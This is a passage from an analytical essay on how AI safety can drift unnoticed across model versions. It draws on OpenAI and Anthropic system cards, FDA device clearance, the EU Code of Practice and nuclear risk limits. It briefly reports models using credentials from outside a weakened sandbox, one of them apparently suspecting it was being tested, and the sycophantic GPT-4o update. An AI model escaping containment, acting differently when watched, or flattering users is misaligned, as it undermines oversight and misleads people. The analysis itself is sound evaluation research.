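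The August release also resembles the "split predicate" of the ASR hip, in which each feature came from a different older device. Its safety scores come from a comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, and some of its capability ratings come from a comparison with the July GPT-5.6. OpenAI also tested safe behavior with the least reasoning, because most people use that quick setting, and capabilities with the most, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. But tests at the quick setting provide little evidence about whether the model stays safe when it is most capable, and paying users can now choose how much it reasons.

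### Why the published differences do not add up

OpenAI advises against measuring cumulative drift by adding up the changes in successive system cards. It says scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time.

The published scores confirm the warning. GPT-5.3 Instant appears as the new model in its own system card and as an earlier model in the August card, so its scores should make the two cards comparable. But OpenAI reported a self-harm score of 89.5% in the first card and 84.6% in the second. The model's extremism score was 100% in May and 94.3% in August. The table shows two ways of estimating the total change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, in percentage points.

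| Category | Change to GPT-5.3 Instant (its own card) | Change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol (August card) | Sum of the changes | Last published score minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | −2.8 | +8.8 | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| Sexual content | −6.0 | +2.6 | −3.4 | −1.2 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | +8.9 | +6.3 | +15.2 | +16.5 |

The two estimates differ because the linking model's score changed between cards. Neither is reliable, because adding the changes is valid only if a point is worth the same on each version of the test, and subtracting the first score from the last is valid only if the test never changed.

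The reference model can change too. OpenAI takes its comparison values from recent snapshots of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. The name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two different models by the time OpenAI used it as the reference for Astra. If a developer updates the old model under the same name, the next comparison uses a different model from the one tested in the last comparison.

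Sometimes a developer changes its tests so much that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test, which measures how well a model resists prompts designed to get around its safety training. The August card still included a test of attacks hidden in connected services, on which every listed model scored at least 99.8%. A month later, OpenAI retired that test because recent models had nearly reached the maximum. It also changed the name of its main measure to "safe completion rate" and described it as covering the model's actions as well as its responses.

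Test prompts can also be biased in favor of newer models. OpenAI built its main set of hard prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of prompts, partly at random. If a developer builds a test from the prompts that the older model failed, the newer one will look safer because it will pass some of them by luck. A developer who did this before every release could report an improvement each time even if its models never became safer.

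OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to do poorly on one of Astra's jailbreak tests, because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also improved against a different set of attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is better evidence that it is more robust.

Comparisons within one table avoid most of these problems if the developer runs every model on the same prompts with the same grader. The August table, which covers six models, is therefore much more informative than six separate announcements, but it goes back only to GPT-5.3 Instant. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests later in September, after Astra's release, it similarly ran Astra on the new versions and added the results to the card.

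### The GPT-4o update

Changes that each passed their own check can also interact to cause problems in a new version. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

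The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

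OpenAI released the new model after comparing it with the previous version. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

This is good evidence against checking changes one at a time, which Shapiro recommends for most devices. It is weaker evidence about drift over many versions, since the harm appeared in a single update. Using the same tests to compare the update with a much older model would not have helped either, because none of them measured the behavior that changed. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the quantitative results are good.

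### One score and two reference models

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, show how much the choice of reference model can affect a comparison. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

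Mythos 5.2 looks unchanged compared with Opus 5.5, but about twelve times better compared with Mythos 5, the predecessor its name suggests. Both comparisons are accurate, and Anthropic published the figures for all three models, so readers can make both.

The choice of reference model would matter more if the new model had done badly. A model that broke the rules in 15% of scenarios would be a large improvement on Mythos 5 but would break them more than four times as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who could choose the reference after seeing the results could nearly always find one that made the new model look good. Neither comparison shows whether 3.1% is acceptable for a model with strong hacking skills. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so its low rate may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

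### Independent tests of many versions

Outside researchers could avoid changing tests by running every version of a model on the same set of prompts. Few such tests of safe behavior exist. The study of constraint violations in nine product families and the study of attacks with text and images both compared older and newer models directly, but neither followed one developer's releases month by month. The longest series of ChatGPT versions in this section that were scored on a common safety test comes from OpenAI.

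Capability tests are easier to find. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tests OpenAI's models before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model outscored every human expert on all four benchmarks of biological knowledge, and every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. Because SecureBio can compare a new model with all the earlier ones it has tested, it could see a slow rise even if each step were small. The human scores also provide a reference that does not change with each release. But these benchmarks measure what a model knows, not how readily it would help with a weapon.

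Independent testers change their tests too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Astra 61 and Luna 52 on an overall index of capability. Another edition, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Luna*, gives them 53 and 38. The gap grew from 9 points to 15 although the models have the same names and settings. At least one of the component tests has a new version number in the second edition, which may explain part of the change. Comparing Luna's score from one edition with Astra's from the other would give a gap of either 1 point or 23.

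Outsiders can test an old model only while its developer still offers it, and developers often withdraw models within a year or two. Outsiders also have to keep their prompts private so that developers do not train on them.

### Comparison with competitors' models

Developers also compare their models with those of other companies. In a marginal risk analysis, a developer estimates how much its model would add to the risk that other models and tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed this approach for models whose weights anyone can download. For example, an evaluator would compare how much such a model helps people make a biological weapon with how much a search engine already helps them.

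There are good reasons to compare a new model with existing tools. If a model gives no more help to an attacker than a free model that is already on thousands of computers, withholding it prevents little harm and denies other people its benefits. A careful company that holds back may also lose customers to a careless one. And an analysis that ignores existing tools would attribute to a new model risks that would exist without it.

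But the existing level of risk includes the risk from earlier models, which companies may have justified in the same way. Suppose three developers take turns releasing models, and each lets a release raise the yearly chance of a disaster by at most 0.1 percentage points above the current level. After 30 releases, the chance could be three percentage points higher, although nobody broke the rule. The arithmetic is the same as for a lineage with a non-inferiority margin, except that every company's releases count toward the total. As in a predicate chain, the releases come from different companies, so no single developer has all the models and test results needed to measure the drift.

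Safeguards can weaken in a similar way. If one company releases a dangerous model without a filter, a second can argue that its own filter no longer prevents much harm, and a third can then cite both to justify dropping its own. Even before any dangerous model is released, two developers who each expect the other to launch one soon can each treat their own launch as a small addition to the risk.

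The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

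The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets different conditions. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

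OpenAI's last condition prevents it from matching the least careful company, but the standard OpenAI must meet still falls whenever that company lowers its own. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall risk addresses accumulation more directly, because the company must describe the total risk as well as its own small addition. But the promise requires only disclosure and advocacy. Neither company's conditions set a maximum for the total risk from a series of small additions.

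## Comparing every version with a fixed, fully assessed model

A developer can measure cumulative drift by keeping the last model it assessed in full as a fixed baseline and testing it again alongside each new version. In the earlier example, a lineage starts by handling 95% of harmful prompts safely and loses one percentage point with every version. With 1,000 prompts per model, evaluators who compare neighboring versions will usually miss each drop, but a comparison with the assessed model will soon show the total decline.

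| Versions since the full assessment | Total loss (points) | Chance of a flag against the predecessor | Chance of a flag against the assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | 47% |
| 3 | 3 | 13% | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 12% | 94% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 99% |

A fixed baseline does not make the test better at detecting one small drop, so detection is still delayed. With monthly releases, evaluators would probably notice this decline within about three months.

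### Keeping and retesting the old model

A developer needs more than the weights to restore an old model. The model's answers also depend on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools it can use, how long it can reason and the software that runs it. The developer has to keep all of these, along with the prompts, graders and results from the full assessment. The stored copy also needs a unique label, because a product name such as GPT-5.6 Sol can cover more than one model. Before each comparison, evaluators can repeat a few of the original tests on the stored model. If its scores have changed by more than chance would explain, something in the setup has changed.

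A developer that keeps a baseline model has to protect its weights from theft for as long as it stores them, even if no customer still uses the model. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

Evaluators then give the baseline, the predecessor and the new version the same prompts and use the same graders for all three. If the developer keeps reusing a baseline score that is a point too low by chance, every later version will look a point safer than it is. Testing the baseline on 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 cuts the standard error of its score from about 0.7 points to 0.2, and the developer pays for the extra prompts only once for each set of tests.

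It is still worth comparing each new version with its predecessor, because this can reveal problems that a comparison with the baseline misses. In the table below, "no worse" means the new version has passed a non-inferiority test with a preset margin.

| Compared with the predecessor | Compared with the assessed model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | No worse | No drift large enough for the tests to detect |
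| No worse | Worse | Small losses have built up over several versions |
| Worse | No worse | The new version has lost some of the gains since the assessment |
| Worse | Worse | A sudden drop, or the latest in a series of losses |

When a developer replaces a test, it has to run the fully assessed model on the new one. Suppose that model scored 96% on the old prompts and the current version scores 80% on a harder set. Nobody can tell from these two figures whether safety has declined. If the assessed model scores 81% on the harder set, there has been almost no drift, but a score of 92% would mean a lot. OpenAI's August 2026 table already compares six recent models in this way. With a fixed baseline, every such table would include the last fully assessed model, however old it was.

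Old models can also become more capable as people build better tools for them. Suppose the assessed model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks during its assessment and solves 35% with today's tools, while the new version solves 45% with today's tools. The new version is only ten points ahead when both models use the same tools. But the developer judged the risk acceptable based on the 20% figure, so the change that matters for that judgment is 25 points. Evaluators need to run the old model once with its original tools and once with the current ones to see how much of the change comes from the new model.

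### FDA's rules for changing a cleared device

FDA uses a fixed reference for changes that manufacturers make to their own devices between clearances. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) only for a major change in intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017), FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the "original device", normally the version in their most recently cleared 510(k). They can make several changes without a new submission and record them in their own files, but they should submit a new 510(k) once "the cumulative effect of individual changes" reaches the threshold.

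Suppose the manufacturer of an infusion pump changes the motor one year and the tubing the next, and each change makes the dose slightly less accurate. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, it might consider neither change significant. Under FDA's guidance, it compares the pump that has both changes with the pump FDA cleared.

Manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, because changes can interact, as they seem to have done in the GPT-4o update. A new 510(k) should also describe earlier changes that FDA has not reviewed, if they concern details that the first submission would have covered. It would mention a new warning on the label, for example, but not a new resistor on a circuit board.

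FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies the same comparison to software. It says that software faults tend to be systematic, so manufacturers can't use traditional statistics to estimate how likely they are. If manufacturers cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, they should judge the risk by how severe the harm would be. AI evaluators have a similar problem with failures that are disastrous but too rare to appear in a few thousand prompts. Two models can have the same average score even if only one has such a fault.

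The FDA's threshold applies to improvements as well as losses. A manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer or more effective will probably need a new 510(k). A similar rule for AI models would cover rising capabilities as well as weakening safeguards.

In the 1990s, FDA was already telling manufacturers to assess changes cumulatively, by comparing each one with their most recently cleared device. The threshold for a new submission has caused more trouble. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011, but manufacturers said the new version would enormously increase the number of submissions, and Congress forced the agency to withdraw it in 2012. AI developers may well resist a fixed baseline for the same reason, since it triggers more reviews than one that moves with every release when changes mostly go in one direction.

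FDA's reference is fixed only until the next clearance. *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) describes a faster route for manufacturers that change their own devices. The manufacturer uses its existing device as the predicate and submits summaries instead of complete test reports. FDA generally finishes the review within 30 days, instead of the usual 90, because it can rely on its earlier review of the details. The route is open only if the change needs no performance data or if there are well-established methods for testing it. A manufacturer could still use it repeatedly, and each clearance would set a new starting point for counting changes. That starting point may also never have had a full assessment.

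### Planned changes under section 515C

Congress ruled out one kind of moving reference in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. Under this section, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, FDA can accept a manufacturer's plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA issued its current guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

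A version changed under one of these plans cannot serve as a predicate. Suppose FDA clears version 1 of a program that reads chest X-rays, together with a plan for retraining it, and the manufacturer retrains it four times. Anyone who wants to cite the program as a predicate must compare their own device with version 1, even if hospitals now use only version 5. FDA can accept the plan only if version 1 is safe and effective without the changes and the changed program would remain substantially equivalent to version 1's own predicate, which is an older device.

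AI developers could adopt a similar rule. They could release an update after a light comparison with the baseline, but could not use that update as the baseline for the next one. Their rule would need to be stricter than Congress's in requiring a full assessment before a developer moves the baseline. Under Congress's rule, version 5 would presumably become a valid predicate if the manufacturer later got a separate clearance for it, even though a clearance is itself only a comparison.

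### Newer predicates

FDA has also worried that predicates are too old. In November 2018 it proposed steering manufacturers toward newer ones, so that manufacturers would compare their new devices with the benefits and risks of modern technology. It considered publishing a list of cleared devices that relied on older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old, and asked for comments in January 2019.

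The comments led FDA to drop the focus on age, as it explains in the draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). An old implant may have years of data on how patients fare with it, whereas recent software is more likely to have modern protection against hacking. FDA instead recommended that manufacturers choose a predicate with four qualities:

- FDA cleared it on the basis of well-established test methods.
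- It performs at least as safely and as well as expected.
- It has no unresolved safety problems from its design or use.
- It has had no recall because of its design.

The recall studies suggest that it is worth keeping faulty ancestors out of predicate chains. The last two recommendations should help to do this, but they would not reveal drift.

A newer predicate can raise the standard, since a manufacturer that cites a device from 2020 has to match decades of improvements that a device from 1976 lacks. But requiring newer predicates also changes the reference more often. If every predicate had to be less than ten years old, a chain covering 40 years would have at least five links. Everhart and colleagues also found that devices with newer predicates were slightly more likely to be recalled, which is another reason for caution.

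In 2018 the FDA also wanted manufacturers to make more use of "objective performance criteria", which are fixed standards a device must meet. These avoid the problem of choosing a predicate, much as OpenAI's capability thresholds do not depend on its previous model. Such standards work only for properties that someone has defined and measured in advance.

### The EU Code's safe reference models

Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security Chapter in the EU's Code of Practice has rules for comparing one AI model with another. The Code appeared on July 10, 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists no later version. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

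The first part of the appendix defines a "safe reference model". A model usually qualifies once it has completed the Code's full assessment, its risks have been found acceptable, and the AI Office has received the developer's report on it. Such a model is the kind of fixed, fully assessed baseline described above.

A model can also qualify as a reference if it was on the market before the Code was published. This resembles the treatment of medical devices that were on sale before May 28, 1976, though the developers of leading AI models had at least run their own safety tests. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. The exception should matter less each year, because a new model must be roughly as capable as its reference or less so, and the best models of mid-2025 are now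 well behind the newest ones. It will mostly help developers of smaller and cheaper models.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer must have all the information it would need to assess that model in full, including the weights. A developer would therefore struggle to justify using a competitor's closed model based on published scores, whereas DePuy could cite a competitor's hip implant. Each comparison under the appendix also applies to a single version of a model, so a developer cannot use a product name that covers several.

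Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If a model loses its status as a reference, any developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This is a useful protection against reference models that turn out to be faulty. The FDA limits which devices a new submission can cite, but many meshes descended from the ProteGen Sling stayed on sale long after ProteGen had left the market.

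### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The second part of the appendix contains three conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than its reference with respect to a particular risk:

- After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause large-scale harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
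- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in measurement and gaps in what it knows about the reference.

These conditions protect better against rising capabilities than against weakening safe behavior. The developer must run capability benchmarks, but a difference in the new model's tendencies matters only if it is "known". A developer that did not test for dishonesty might not know that its new model was less honest than the reference. The Code's wider requirement to evaluate a model's tendencies should reduce this problem, but that requirement does not include a direct comparison with the reference. The Code also sets no numerical limit for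 a "minor" increase.

A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, and the appendix does not require it to use the same reference model for all of them. The developer could compare a model with one predecessor for biological weapons and with another for cyberattacks, which would resemble the "split predicate" of the ASR hip.

A similarly safe model is exempt from independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer is also exempt from the Code's six-month reports. Outsiders therefore get fewer chances to notice drift in the models that the developer considers unchanged. In return, the developer must explain to the AI Office how both the new model and its reference meet the conditions.

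### Can a similarly safe model become a reference?

Suppose model A goes through the full assessment, including external evaluation, and model B skips the external evaluation because it qualifies as similarly safe to A. If the developer can then use B as the reference for model C, the Code permits a chain much like the one in device clearance. The minor increases allowed at each step could add up, and A would still be the only model that outsiders had evaluated.

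The appendix does not explicitly allow or forbid this. The argument for allowing it is that signatories must complete the full assessment before they put any model on the market. Since B is on the market, its signatory must have completed that assessment, skipping external evaluation only because the Code exempts similarly safe models. If B's risks are acceptable and the AI Office has the report, B appears to meet the definition of a safe reference model.

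The argument against comes from the rule that a developer whose reference model loses its status may have to finish "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This wording implies that a similarly safe model has not completed all of it. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing large-scale risks, and a chain of exemptions would work against that purpose.

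The second argument is stronger, but it relies on an inference from a clause about something else. The uncertainty also matters if A loses its status. B's developer would clearly have six months to act, but the Code doesn't cover a model C that relied on B. The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code's concepts, so it could settle both questions without waiting for the next review. It could adopt the approach of section 515C and require C's developer to compare C with A.

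### Anthropic's "significantly more capable" test

Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its publicly released models. Between reports, it must also publish a risk analysis of any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (such as an AI system sabotaging important work) and the automation of research and development.

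This would work as a fixed baseline for capabilities if only thorough analyses counted, because small gains would add up until a new model was significantly more capable than the last one Anthropic had analyzed thoroughly. But a system card or "other public artifact" can count as a public analysis, and the policy sets no minimum standard for one. It does list in detail the contents of a Risk Report, including evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk.

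Suppose "significantly" means a lead of ten points on a capability index. Anthropic publishes a thorough analysis of model A. In the system cards for B and C, it briefly concludes that each model's risks are similar to those of the previous model.

| Model | Capability score | Lead over A | Lead over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | None | None |
| B | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 108 | 8 | 4 |
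| D | 112 | 12 | 4 |

If only the analysis of A counts, D triggers the rule because it is 12 points ahead of A. If the short passages count too, D does not trigger it because it is only four points ahead of C. Publishing thin analyses therefore reduces how often the rule requires a new one. This gap in the wording is not evidence that Anthropic's own analyses are thin.

The policy's wording is also loose because it joins the three kinds of risk with "or". Taken literally, this means a model becomes part of the reference group once Anthropic has analyzed any one of them. A thorough study of a model's ability to help make biological weapons could then raise the threshold at which its successors must be analyzed for misalignment.

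For publicly released models, the rule also depends only on capability, so a new version that was no more capable but much more willing to deceive users would not trigger it. Anthropic has a better test for models it uses internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analyzed.

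An earlier commitment by Anthropic was closer to a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, according to its February update (Anthropic, 2026). It published one for Opus 4.6. Because the commitment named a particular model, later releases could not change the point of comparison, though Anthropic still had to decide what "clearly" meant.

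The regular Risk Reports limit how long drift could go unnoticed because of a thin analysis. In each one, Anthropic has to estimate the remaining risk in absolute terms, though it can group similar models if it justifies doing so. Anthropic could fix most of the problem that remains between reports by counting a model as analyzed only if the analysis met the standard of a Risk Report.

### Problems with an old baseline

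A baseline goes out of date even if nobody changes it, because people find new attacks, connect models to new tools and use them for new purposes. Signatories of the EU Code have to update a model's risk report if its use changes enough to undermine their case that the risks are acceptable, or if better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the earlier results. Retesting the old model can reveal such a problem. Suppose the assessed model resisted 95% of the attacks known at the time but resists only 60% of today's, while the new version resists 70%. The new version is better, but its developer can no longer rely on the old assessment, because the assessed model might not pass today.

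Tests can also become too easy or too hard to compare the two models. If both handle nearly every harmful prompt safely, evaluators need harder prompts. The old model may solve none of the tasks in a modern test of dangerous capabilities, which makes a modest gain hard to distinguish from a huge one. A set of tasks that ranges from easy to very hard reduces this problem. Evaluators could instead link the two models through an intermediate version, but that would bring back a chain of comparisons, each with some error. A new model far more capable than the old one needs a new full assessment anyway, so the exact size of the gap matters less.

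Using a fixed baseline model should not stop a developer from changing its tests, as long as it can still run the old model on the new ones. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance, partly because tests chosen in advance might miss emerging risks and partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

Some new hazards have no counterpart in the old model. A chatbot that cannot run code will never take a password from another part of a computer. If a later model that can run code does so in 3% of tests, the old model's score of zero does not help anyone decide whether 3% is acceptable. Leaving the test out because the old model could not take it would be worse, since the new model might then match the baseline on every remaining test. FDA's question about whether new technology raises different safety questions and the EU Code's condition about new ways to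 cause harm are both meant to catch such cases, but they depend on somebody thinking of the hazard.

A developer can also lose later improvements and still beat a weak baseline. Feng and colleagues' Baseline rule failed this way in one simulation. Adding a comparison with the predecessor only partly solves the problem. Suppose the share of harmful prompts that a lineage handles safely rises from the baseline's 80% to 90%, then falls by one point per version. Evaluators may miss each drop when they compare a version with its predecessor, and the first nine versions after the peak still beat the baseline. To catch the decline, evaluators would have to compare each version with the best earlier one as well.

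The original assessment may also have been wrong. If evaluators missed a serious fault in the baseline, a successor with the same fault will pass the comparison, much as later metal hips could match the poor designs they were based on. Conversely, if the assessed model refused many harmless medical questions and the graders counted every refusal as safe, a more helpful successor would look worse. Graders can correct this by applying the current policy to both models' answers, but a fault nobody has noticed will remain until somebody assesses the model afresh.

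## Limiting total change since the last full assessment

Retesting a fixed baseline shows a developer how much its models have changed, but not how much change is too much. A cumulative cap settles this in advance by requiring a new full assessment once the total change since the last one reaches a set limit. The FDA's rule for changes between clearances is a loose cap of this kind. Manufacturers should submit a new 510(k) when the combined effect of their changes becomes significant, a threshold that is easier to dispute than a numerical limit.

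### How a cap works

The developer chooses a measure, such as the share of harmful prompts a model handles safely, its score on a set of hacking tasks, or the computing power used to train it. It then sets a limit on the total change since the last full assessment and keeps a running total of the change at each release. If a planned release would take the total to the limit, the developer assesses that version in full before releasing it. If the developer finds the risks acceptable, that version becomes the new baseline and the total goes back to zero.

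The right limit depends on how close the last fully assessed model is to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose evaluators think a model would need much stronger safeguards if it could solve 60% of the hacking tasks, and the assessed model solves 40%. Capping the total increase at ten points leaves another ten for measurement errors. A cap of 25 points would let a later version exceed 60% without triggering an assessment. If the assessed model already solved 55% of the tasks, a ten-point cap would also be too high.

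Each measure needs its own total, so that gains on one cannot hide losses on another.

### Summed change and net change

There are two ways to calculate the total. The summed change adds up the size of every step, whether gain or loss. The net change is the difference between the current version and the baseline. The two differ when some steps reverse earlier ones, as in this invented lineage.

| Version | Prompts handled safely | Change from previous version | Summed change | Net change |
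|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 95% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 93% | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 94% | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 92% | −2 | 5 | −3 |
| 4 | 94% | +2 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | 92% | −2 | 9 | −3 |

With a cap of five points, the summed change triggers a full assessment at version 3, but the net change never does. If every step had been a loss, the two totals would have been the same size.

The net change is the better guide to whether the measured behavior has become worse. The summed change is more useful for judging what the tests may have missed, because each retraining alters the model, and returning to an old score on one test does not restore the old behavior everywhere else.

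But the summed change also includes noise from each test. If two identical models each handle 95% of prompts safely, testing each on 1,000 prompts will show an average gap of about 0.8 points between them, in one direction or the other. Ten releases that changed nothing would therefore produce about eight points of summed change, and a five-point cap would typically trigger by the seventh. Comparing the tenth version directly with the baseline would be off by only about 0.8 points on average.

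It therefore makes sense to measure the net change in test scores directly, rather than add up the changes between successive versions. Summing suits quantities that only grow, such as the computing power a developer has used for training since the last assessment. A limit on the sum also does not limit the net change if the measure is one like Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the divergence between the first and last versions can be larger than the sum of the divergences between successive versions.

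### Compute triggers in early AI safety policies

AI developers have used cumulative caps before. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, its term for a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. A model met this standard in either of two cases:

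- Its effective compute was at least four times that of the last assessed model.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, although the executive responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a developer doubles the computing power and finds a method that gets the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from performance on tests in areas such as coding and science.

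The increases from one version to the next multiply. In the example below, each version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and the developer releases all of them within six months.

| Version | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last assessed model | Full assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | Already done |
| B | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
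| C | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | No |
| D | 1.5 times | 3.38 times | No |
| E | 1.5 times | 5.06 times | Yes |

A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor would never see a rise of more than 1.5 times, so it would never have to assess another model. Measured from A, the fourth step crosses the limit and overshoots it, since E is already five times A. A developer therefore has to set the limit some way below the point where it expects trouble.

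In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would run evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If the increase in compute is measured from version A, a twofold limit would have triggered an evaluation at version C, and a sixfold limit at the version after E.

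Anthropic's time limit was originally three months as well. According to the changelog in a later version of its policy, Anthropic extended the limit to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of testing more comprehensively and improving their methods. The same update dropped a required safety buffer of sixfold effective compute, because Anthropic thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the buffer's size. Without a known buffer, any particular size of cap is hard to justify.

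None of these numbers is still in use. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the doubling rule with a list of what its framework covers, including every frontier model it plans to release and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI said it now had automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision calls for regular evaluations of its most powerful models and of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The company's announcement focused on other changes, such as stronger security and ways to address the risk of deceptive AI.

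Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0, in February 2026, in favor of periodic risk reports and an early form of its "significantly more capable" test. The changelog describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no specific reason for removing the trigger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes two general reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic feared falling behind less careful competitors if it slowed down alone, and the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

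Version 3.0 still kept one useful feature of a cap, because the models in the latest risk report stayed the reference until the next report. Version 3.4 weakened this by letting shorter public analyses change the reference between reports.

The replacements are more flexible and cover some things that compute misses, but "exceptional" and "unexpectedly large" describe single jumps. In the example, Version E is five times as far along as A, though no one would call any step between them exceptional.

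### Limits on added risk at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits on change for much longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews proposed changes to the conditions under which it licensed a power plant. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how a plant operator can use risk estimates to support such a change. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998 and last revised it in January 2018.

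The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents with severe fuel damage per year of reactor operation. Engineers estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment with the chances of human error and of events such as fires and earthquakes. The NRC sorts proposed changes by how much they would increase core damage frequency.

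| Added core damage frequency per reactor year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A change should also satisfy a second set of limits, each ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early on.

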